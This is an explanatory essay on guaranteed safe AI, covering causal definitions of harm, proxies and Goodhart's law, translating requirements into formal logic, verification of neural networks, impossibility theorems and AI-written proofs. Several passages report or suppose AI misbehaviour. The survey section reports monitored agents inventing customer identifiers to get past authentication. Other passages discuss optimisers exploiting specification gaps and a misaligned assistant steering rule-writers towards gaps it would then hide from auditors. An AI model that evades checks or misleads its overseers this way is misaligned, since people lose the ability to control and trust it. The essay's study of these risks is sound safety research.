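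*Strict* harm also requires that the actual outcome be no better than what would really have followed from the alternative. Suppose an autonomous car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, with a default of 1. If we hold fixed the fact that his car never hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would really have led to the worse crash.

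Bob insists that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third option, steering into the fence becomes strict harm. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength, because it shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about. The flexibility is more of a problem in a safety specification, because the verifier needs one answer and whoever lists the options can determine it.

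A case in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) poses a more serious problem for the definition. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters, A and B, watch the river. A will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and B will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and B kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so the officer's choice seems harmless. But if we hold fixed that A did not shoot and suppose that the officer had attempted a rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The officer's choice therefore counts as harm, and even as strict harm, since a tie satisfies the extra condition. Lowering the default far enough to clear the officer would also clear B. A gatekeeper that enforced this definition would forbid the officer from staying on the bank but permit a rescue attempt that could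 not succeed.

Richens and his co-authors define harm by comparing an act with a default action, and they let the analyst choose which causal paths to count. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more effective thief from stealing $2. In another, a marksman kills a captive painlessly, which prevents a torturer from killing him slowly. The causal models are identical apart from their labels, but intuitively the thief harmed Bob and the marksman did not harm the captive. A formula that uses only the causal structure and the ranking of outcomes cannot give both answers, so someone has to supply a further judgement.

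Comparing options by how many people they harm can also lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with tuberculosis treatments, where outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the others |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half the patients, 5 for the other half |
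| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the others |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A gatekeeper that approved any change helping at least as many people as it harmed would approve the switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then the switch from strong to weak, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

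Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which cannot produce such a circle. If the outcome numbers are utilities, all three options average 3.5. However, averaging requires people to agree on numbers, not just a ranking, and allows large gains for some patients to outweigh damage to others. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to degrees of harm and argue that simply adding up everyone's expected harm is not always appropriate.

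Halpern also co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and others. In an appendix, they sketch a version of the causal definition. They call it an appealing starting point but admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### When a strong optimiser works against a proxy

Designers who cannot define harm may use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually tracks it. For the temperature-controlled tank, they might require that the thermometer never reads above 50 degrees. This works while the thermometer and the tank heat up together. If the controller can operate a cold-water spray, it can satisfy the rule by spraying the thermometer while the tank overheats. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

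A flawed proxy becomes more dangerous as the system searches more plans. Suppose the proxy scores plans correctly except for one in a million, which is harmful but gets a perfect score. A system that considers ten plans has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers ten million has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, and will then prefer it to any correctly scored plan with a lower score. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning.

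A gatekeeper only accepts or rejects proposals, with no reward for passing by a wide margin, but the AI system still searches the accepted proposals for the best way to do its task. If the specification omits a danger, and ignoring that danger makes the task faster or cheaper, proposals that exploit the gap will be among those the system ranks highest.

Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices, but the same choices may have more than one explanation. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or dislike the traffic lights inland. Observing more of the same commutes won't show which, and a system that learned the wrong explanation could choose the wrong route once roadworks bring traffic lights to the coast road.

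*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which two openly available language models handled simulated customer transactions while a monitor checked their actions. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the normal route, agents often made up customer identifiers to get past authentication. The share of bad actions blocked was evidently a poor measure of whether the agents did the job properly. Nobody has replicated the figures, and both models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a much stronger system would search for gaps.

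### What proponents would specify instead

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that designers state which conditions a system must never enter, rather than everything people value, and set its performance targets separately. The task is then to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden region. For a power grid, that region might include any state in which a cable is too hot or a hospital has no power. This approach works well when engineers can describe the danger with measurable quantities, but poorly for a harm like a ruined reputation, which has no obvious boundary in those terms.

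Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. Nobody can write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but designers can write one for a car's distance from obstacles. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react. It covers 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, so to stop 2 metres short of an obstacle it must detect the obstacle from 37 metres away. The detector may misclassify a pedestrian as a cyclist without breaking the rule, provided it detects that something is there. The designers still have to establish separately that it will.

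AI systems could help people find mistakes in a specification. Suppose one candidate rule for the hospital's list requires only the correct order, and another also requires the same entries. An AI system could point out that an empty list satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, and a person would immediately see which rule was wrong. Ammann also suggests using AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a single specification. These methods make it easier to notice an omission, but they cannot show that none remain, and a person still has to recognise that a consequence is bad.

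Proponents also want the public to have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Ammann points out that outsiders can audit an explicit specification, whereas it is often unclear how a set of written principles affects a trained model's behaviour. A public body could decide that a system may cause at most one death in ten million hours of operation. Public deliberation could also settle some of the judgements that the causal definition leaves open, such as what people are entitled to expect by default. But a limit on deaths is easy to write because people mostly agree on what counts as a death, while "serious psychological harm" would have to be defined before anyone could verify that a system stays within a limit on it.

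### Can AI translate requirements into formal language?

Most people state their requirements in ordinary language, and few can read temporal logic. As AI systems get better at proving the specifications they receive, translating the requirements correctly matters more. Dantas and colleagues found that language models follow the grammar of a formal language more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong, so a verifier can approve an unsafe plan.

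The survey's main figures on whether translations preserve meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. A translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to a correct version, even if it is written differently. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best model with additional training reached 34.2%.

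Another study in the survey, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. The model translated 49 (44%) correctly into temporal logic. One requirement was that a system use a weighted average until certain conditions ended the calculation. The model left out the "until" operator, so its formula did not limit the averaging to the right period. The researchers proposed breaking complicated requirements into simpler parts before translating them. According to Dantas and colleagues, this reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and no study has reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

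Even a much lower error rate could be too high. If a model had a 99% chance of translating each of the 112 requirements correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 32% chance of translating them all correctly.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the Planetarium figures as very low, since they come from one benchmark, and planning problems differ from safety requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) used newer models (GPT 5.2, GPT 5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5). It compared their formulas for 15 requirements with translations made by hand beforehand, judging them by meaning rather than exact wording. Fifteen requirements are too few to establish high reliability, since even a perfect score would be compatible,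 at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 18%.

Some requirements have more than one reasonable meaning, so better models will not remove every error. "Alert the nurse if the patient's pulse is high until the doctor arrives" could mean that the alarm sounds continuously or only once. Some translation tools therefore ask the user about ambiguous requirements. Dantas and colleagues report that mistakes still occur, particularly with unfamiliar requirements.

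### Systems that influence people's minds

The causal definition of harm requires a utility for each outcome, but an AI system can change what a person values. Suppose it persuades a man to give up his job, friends and savings for a cause, and he is delighted with the result. He is much worse off by his old preferences but better off by his new ones. Under a rule that always used the old preferences, a teacher whose pupil came to care more about poetry than money would also have done harm. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of utility function open, and mention that a parent's view might count for more than a child's in deciding whether to buy ice cream.

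Requiring the system to be truthful would not solve the problem. A chatbot could tell a patient about every side effect of a medicine and none of its benefits without saying anything false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But the world model would then have to predict their judgement, and a sufficiently persuasive system might bring about outcomes that misled those people too.

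Dickson wrote that nobody should expect "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". He argued that people should therefore be even more sceptical of proofs against harder threats, such as an AI system escaping human control. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, and thinks natural language is so open-ended that a formal specification of safe conversation seems intractable.

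But she rejects the broader conclusion. She intends guaranteed safe AI partly for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. People would receive only narrow results that a verifier can check, so nobody would have to define manipulation. This approach does not help a developer who wants to sell the same system as a general assistant.

If the people writing the specification rely on AI for help, a misaligned assistant could also steer them towards a rule with a gap it can exploit. Ammann wants to use narrow systems for this work and to keep the resulting models open to human audit. Auditors would then have to find the gap, which the assistant would have a reason to hide.

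## Can a neural network be verified, and do impossibility theorems forbid it?

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, so the most direct guarantee would be a proof about the network itself. If the specification covers only the network's inputs and outputs, such a proof needs no model of the outside world. Researchers can already prove useful facts about some networks, but this becomes much harder as networks grow, and several theorems limit what any verifier can do.

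### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*),

and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. Each unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the specification requires that the output never exceeds 1.

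The simplest kind of verifier calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Since *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does *h*₂. The output is therefore at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent when they can never both be positive.

A verifier can do better by splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at least *y*, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *x* is less than *y*, then *h*₁ is 0 and the output is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

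Each hidden unit can be on or off, so verifying a network with *n* hidden units may require checking up to 2^*n* cases. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 units give about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations, such as both units being on in the example, never occur, and a good verifier rules out large groups of them at once.

Better bounds can also make splitting unnecessary. When the input *z* of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (*z* + 1)/2. So *h*₁ is at most (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (*y* − *x* + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, *x* and *y* cancel, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how CROWN does this for whole networks. CROWN expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs, which keeps track of how the units depend on one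 another. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds and splits cases only where the answer is still undecided.

No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly. They translated a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". In one version, each input of the network stands for a variable. One output reaches 1 only if every condition holds, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

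### The largest networks verified so far

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 main sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 1,182.

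| Network | Parameters | Property to verify | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys set rules over whole ranges of flight conditions | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Planned settings stay close enough to the grid's physical limits when demand varies slightly | 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 69 problems |
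| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a given image do not change its label | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same as for VGG16 | 123 proofs in 200 problems |

VGG16 is by far the largest of these networks, but each proof about it covers only a single image and slight changes to it, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The proofs do not cover other images or show that the original label was right. Nobody can write a formal rule for which pictures show a dog, so verifiers instead check that the slight changes do not alter the label.

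The collision-avoidance networks are about 10,000 times smaller, but their specifications are closer to what a safety engineer wants, because the inputs are physical quantities and a proof covers every combination of them within the stated ranges. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per problem. The 47 counterexamples give engineers exact situations in which a network breaks a rule.

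Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify than their size suggests. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but a transformer also multiplies internal quantities together and applies curved functions to them. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The winner's success rate of 61.5% applies to a set of problems that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, leaving out those that a simple method could already prove.

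The team had also removed most problems with counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the proofs were valid. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents bounds that verify many transformer problems that earlier methods could not, with a larger advantage on deeper networks.

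Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it usually becomes less accurate. One such classifier of small photographs labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%. In a competition that included 60 problems from networks of this kind, many of the problems were deliberately hard, and the winning verifier settled 63.3% of the 60.

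In the competition's only set of problems about language, the proofs cover a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier, a separate network with about 4,000 parameters, then labels the list, for example as a medical question or not. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also cannot guarantee that the language model will turn a new paraphrase into a list inside the verified region.

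*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the language model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 texts of ten fragments. A verifier therefore needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

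Another approach limits how strongly the output can react to any change in the input. But the limits for each layer multiply, so if each of 30 layers can double a difference, the overall bound is a factor of about a billion, even if the real network is far less sensitive. Tight limits would also prevent a model from switching its attention sharply from one word to another, which it needs to do to follow exact rules.

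Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splitting the work between two graphics processors. Dividing only the network's weights cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Dividing the calculation as well nearly halved the memory but loosened the bounds, which moved by more than 700 units for one six-layer network. When the verifier split the problem into cases, the numbers it stored for each neuron took up more memory than the weights.

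The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successes with networks of up to a million neurons and noted that most work concerned small changes to images. Verifiers have since become much faster and handle more kinds of network, but the properties they prove about the largest networks are still mostly of this sort. Nobody has come close to proving that a large language model will never help someone build a weapon, and a faster verifier would not be enough, because nobody has formally specified that property.

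### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs. A property proved in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on a real machine if the network's output comes very close to the limit set by that property.

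The competition's organisers have struggled with this. They used to accept counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool might prove the exact property while another found an input that broke only the relaxed version. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If an output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, they neither penalised the tool nor used the result against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes the verdicts reproducible, but a borderline case might still get a different verdict on another machine.

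Designers can leave a margin for rounding error. If the output must not exceed 1, they can prove that it never exceeds 0.99 in exact arithmetic and separately prove that rounding adds less than 0.01. At least one of the competing tools, PyRAT, can account for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on a CPU.

The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the fourth-place tool made 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months. Users would not have to trust any of these programs if they produced proof certificates that a simple checker could verify, and Ladner and colleagues hope to require this eventually.

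### Using the mechanism to shorten the proof

Suppose a network contains 100 copies of the two-unit example, each with its own inputs, and outputs their average. A verifier that splits on which input is larger in every copy faces 2^100 cases, which is too many to check. Someone who notices that each copy computes the difference between its two inputs needs only 100 short proofs, one for each copy, to show that the average never exceeds 1.

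In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Suppose each list has four numbers between 0 and 63. A brute-force proof requires running the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) lists. But if the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a researcher may only have to examine the 4,096 pairs of numbers and work out how much the smaller ones could affect the result.

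Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Each proof gave a lower limit on the network's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits.

The main difficulty for Gross and colleagues was noise. A trained network follows its mechanism only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use. If 1,000 deviations of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't establish their signs must allow for a total of 10. In a large network, this allowance can easily exceed the effect of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues proved how often the networks gave the right answer, whereas a safety guarantee may have to exclude even rare failures.

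In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which words influence one another. Earlier researchers had found that two heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and checked whether each head would keep attending mostly to the same word if the numbers representing all the words changed slightly.

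With the smallest changes tested, one head passed on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. The certificates therefore revealed a difference between two heads that ordinary inspection had put in the same category. With changes four times as large, both heads failed. Even those changes were only about 3% to 7% of the size needed to turn one word into another, so the certificates do not cover replacing a single word.

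On the largest model in the study, which had 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of the cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attempts to find violations suggested that up to 90.9% of the cases might be stable. For layers beyond the first, Zhang and colleagues normally estimate part of the error from samples and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. This is not a proof, although they found no violations in 450 tests.

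### Replacing the network with code

It may be easier to extract what a network has learned as a program, verify that program, and discard the network. For the two-unit example, the program would return the absolute value of *x* − *y*, and its proof would take a line or two. Nobody would have to prove that the program matches the network, because the specification applies to the program. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend this approach.

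In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to turn trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory, into Python code. They trained the networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their software then simplified each network, looked for whole numbers or on-off values in its memory, and searched for formulas that reproduced each update. It produced correct code for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 when asked to write the code directly, but the extraction method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 missed.

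These results show that software can sometimes recover an algorithm from a network without a person studying the network. But people already knew short programs for these tasks. Much of what a language model has learned, such as which phrases sound polite, may not be expressible as a short program, and Michaud's experiment gives no evidence that it is. Language models have become far better at writing code since 2024, so developers may have less reason to extract programs from networks when a model can write a program and its proof directly.

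### Why most designs check the output

Most proposals for guaranteed safe AI avoid these difficulties by checking the network's outputs. A gatekeeper can then check outputs from a network of any size, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

Verified networks are still useful as small controllers that must act too quickly for a proof at every step. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a controller for a simplified drone. The whole network had 275 parameters, and the specification was a condition that helps prove the drone will settle into stable flight. The two best tools resolved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. However, a second small network approximated the drone's physics, so the proofs would apply to a real drone only if somebody also proved how accurate that approximation was.

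### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that no amount of progress could make AI verifiable, usually by appealing to results from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

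Because the halting problem is unsolvable, no test can always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden command. Given any program *M*, we could write a new program that simulates *M* without sending its commands, then sends the forbidden command if *M* stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when *M* stops, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that people could not contain a superintelligent system.

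The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for *every* program. It allows a verifier that sometimes gives no answer, and designers can choose to build only systems that the verifier can handle. Linux takes this approach with small programs that users load into its kernel. Its verifier rejects any program unless it can show that the program will finish and use memory safely. If it rejects a harmless program, the programmer has to rewrite it. Yudkowsky's bridge engineer relies on the same freedom to choose a design.

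Rice's theorem also matters less for a neural network than one might expect, because an ordinary network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and so always stops. For ReLU networks, a complete verifier can in principle decide any property of the kind in the competition, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. An agent that runs a network repeatedly and writes its own programs can run into the halting problem, but its designers can limit its time and memory. A more serious worry, which theorems about arbitrary programs don't resolve, is that the systems people can verify may be much less capable than the ones they want to use.

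### Panigrahy and Sharan's impossibility theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a more specific conflict. They define three properties:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

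According to their theorem, no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI system *A* that always finishes and judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning they stop on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. *G* loops forever if *A* outputs "well-behaved" and stops otherwise.

1. If *A* outputs "well-behaved", *G* never stops, so *A* has made a false claim.
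2. If *A* is safe, it therefore never outputs "well-behaved" for *G*.
3. In that case *G* always stops, so it is well-behaved.

Anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can conclude from this proof that *G* is well-behaved, but *A* can never give that answer. Adding axioms to *A* does not solve the problem, because Panigrahy and Sharan can build a new version of *G* around the improved system. A more general version of the proof, in which *G* checks a written record of *A*'s calculation, covers systems that use randomness or may run forever.

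The human's proof depends on the premise that *A* is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan allow that premise to rest on tests, but then the conclusion about *G* is only as certain as the tests, and few mathematicians would call it proved. If the premise itself has a proof, the theorem is harder to dismiss. Even then, *A* fails because the question depends on *A*'s own answer. People have the same problem. If a program loops forever whenever Alice declares that it will stop, Alice cannot correctly declare that it will stop, though her colleague can. A second AI system could likewise give the correct answer about *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, but their definition of AGI still excludes a system for missing one question of this sort.

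The paper also proves a version with a time limit, which is more relevant to real machines. For any limit of *T* steps, it constructs a program that cannot stop within *T* steps if *A* is safe. A person can prove this in a few lines, but *A* cannot establish it without running for almost *T* steps itself. If *T* is a trillion, *A* must either run for about a trillion steps or answer "don't know".

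Another version relaxes the definition of safety. If *A* answers "halts" 70% of the time, for example, the program only has to stop with a probability between 45% and 95%. Every system that meets this standard and always finishes still never gives a verdict on some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

These theorems matter little for a gatekeeper, which may reject anything it cannot prove safe. A power grid controller does not need to run its own verifier and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, however, that programs may call AI systems in self-referential ways as those systems become more general, and an AI agent might be asked to check software that uses the same agent. A sound verifier would find no proof for the troublesome cases and would reject them. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem does show that a safe system cannot also answer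 every question that people can answer about it. Löb's theorem similarly limits how far an agent can vouch for its own reasoning.

### A limit based on complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that does not depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million bits because no much shorter program can print them.

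Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. By his theorem, every sound formal theory has a limit on *n* beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a theory could prove such a statement for *n* equal to one million. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one of these statements, and prints the *x* in it. The program would contain a description of the theory, perhaps 10,000 bits long, and a few dozen bits to specify one million. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

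Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but that does not follow. The theorem concerns proofs that a case both complies and is complex. The argument uses only the difficulty of proving that the case is complex, which a gatekeeper does not need to do.

Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 kilometres per hour, and the record of each decision includes a million unpredictable bits from a camera. The record is extremely complex, but a verifier can certify it by comparing the speed with 50. More generally, if a program can check whether any given case complies, then a theory that can describe the program's steps can prove compliance in every compliant case, however complex. The older theorems of Gödel and Turing already cover the policies that have no such program.

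Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, which is also what supporters of guaranteed safe AI want. But if his conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach. The recommendation is sensible for policies that a program can check, but the limit he claims does not apply to those policies.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro argues nearly the opposite, that by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. If that were true in general, any failure to prove a system safe would be due to a lack of skill or computing power, or to a real flaw in the system.

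But the theorem covers only statements that are true under every interpretation of the axioms. A safety property may be true of the real system but false under another interpretation that the axioms allow.

If the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, some systems are safe but cannot be proved safe from those axioms. One example is a controller that checks every possible proof from the axioms, in order of length, and opens a dangerous valve only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Consistent axioms yield no such proof, so the valve stays shut forever. But a proof from the axioms that the valve stays shut would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent set of axioms of this strength.

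This does not contradict the completeness theorem. The axioms have other interpretations, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these interpretations, the search succeeds after a number of steps equal to one of the extra numbers. No real computer could run for that many steps, but the axioms alone cannot rule out such a success. Mathematicians can add a stronger axiom and prove that this valve stays shut, but they can then construct a similar controller that searches for a contradiction in the new axioms.

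Omohundro's claim holds for a fully described machine with finite memory. It also holds for any property with a time limit, such as the valve staying shut for the first million steps, because running the controller for that long and recording each step produces a proof.

A physical system can also have a property by luck. Suppose a tank has no cooling and avoids overheating this year only because the summer is mild. The tank is safe this year, but that cannot be proved from a world model that allows for hot summers. The lack of a proof is useful because it shows the designers that they have been relying on the weather. Omohundro also argues that a complex system is very unlikely to be safe by accident, so its designers will need explicit models to make it safe. That argument rests on engineering experience and can be right even though the completeness theorem does not support it.

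## How far has AI lowered the cost of proofs?

Few developers could commit anything close to the 20 person-years that went into verifying seL4. In 2024 and early 2025, supporters of guaranteed safe AI predicted that AI would soon do much of this work. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cited miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems written in formal language, on which the best success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She also expected AI to speed up the writing of world models and specifications. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs but thought that many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification.

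The prediction about proofs has held up well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) reports that a theorem-proving system called Seed-Prover had solved 99.6% of the miniF2F benchmark by August 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line goal, and the 13 million lines passed two independent checkers. The proof follows the argument that Wiles and Taylor found in the 1990s, so it is mainly evidence that AI can turn known mathematics into a form that machines can check.

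### Propose, check and try again

AI systems usually produce such proofs in a loop. One task in the benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues built asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest digit first. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the inputs. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The model reads the specification and writes a program and a proof.
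2. A filter looks for known tricks that would bypass the checker.
3. The checker goes through the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the task is finished. If not, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

Suppose the first program forgets to write the last carried digit, so that 3 + 1 comes out as 0. The proof fails in the case where a carry remains after the last pair of digits, and the error message identifies that case. The second program writes the carry, but the checker still can't prove the loop correct. The model then adds the invariant that, after each step, the digits written so far, together with the carry, have the same value as the digits read so far. The checker accepts this third attempt.

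Developers can also use the checker to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A checker can reward valid proofs automatically, so nobody has to grade the answers.

Repeated attempts are valuable because the checker identifies any valid proof, and failed attempts waste only time and computing power. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one in five attempts and a more than 99% chance in fifty.

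### What people still have to trust

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that a proof, like a needle in a haystack, is hard to find but easy to recognize once found.

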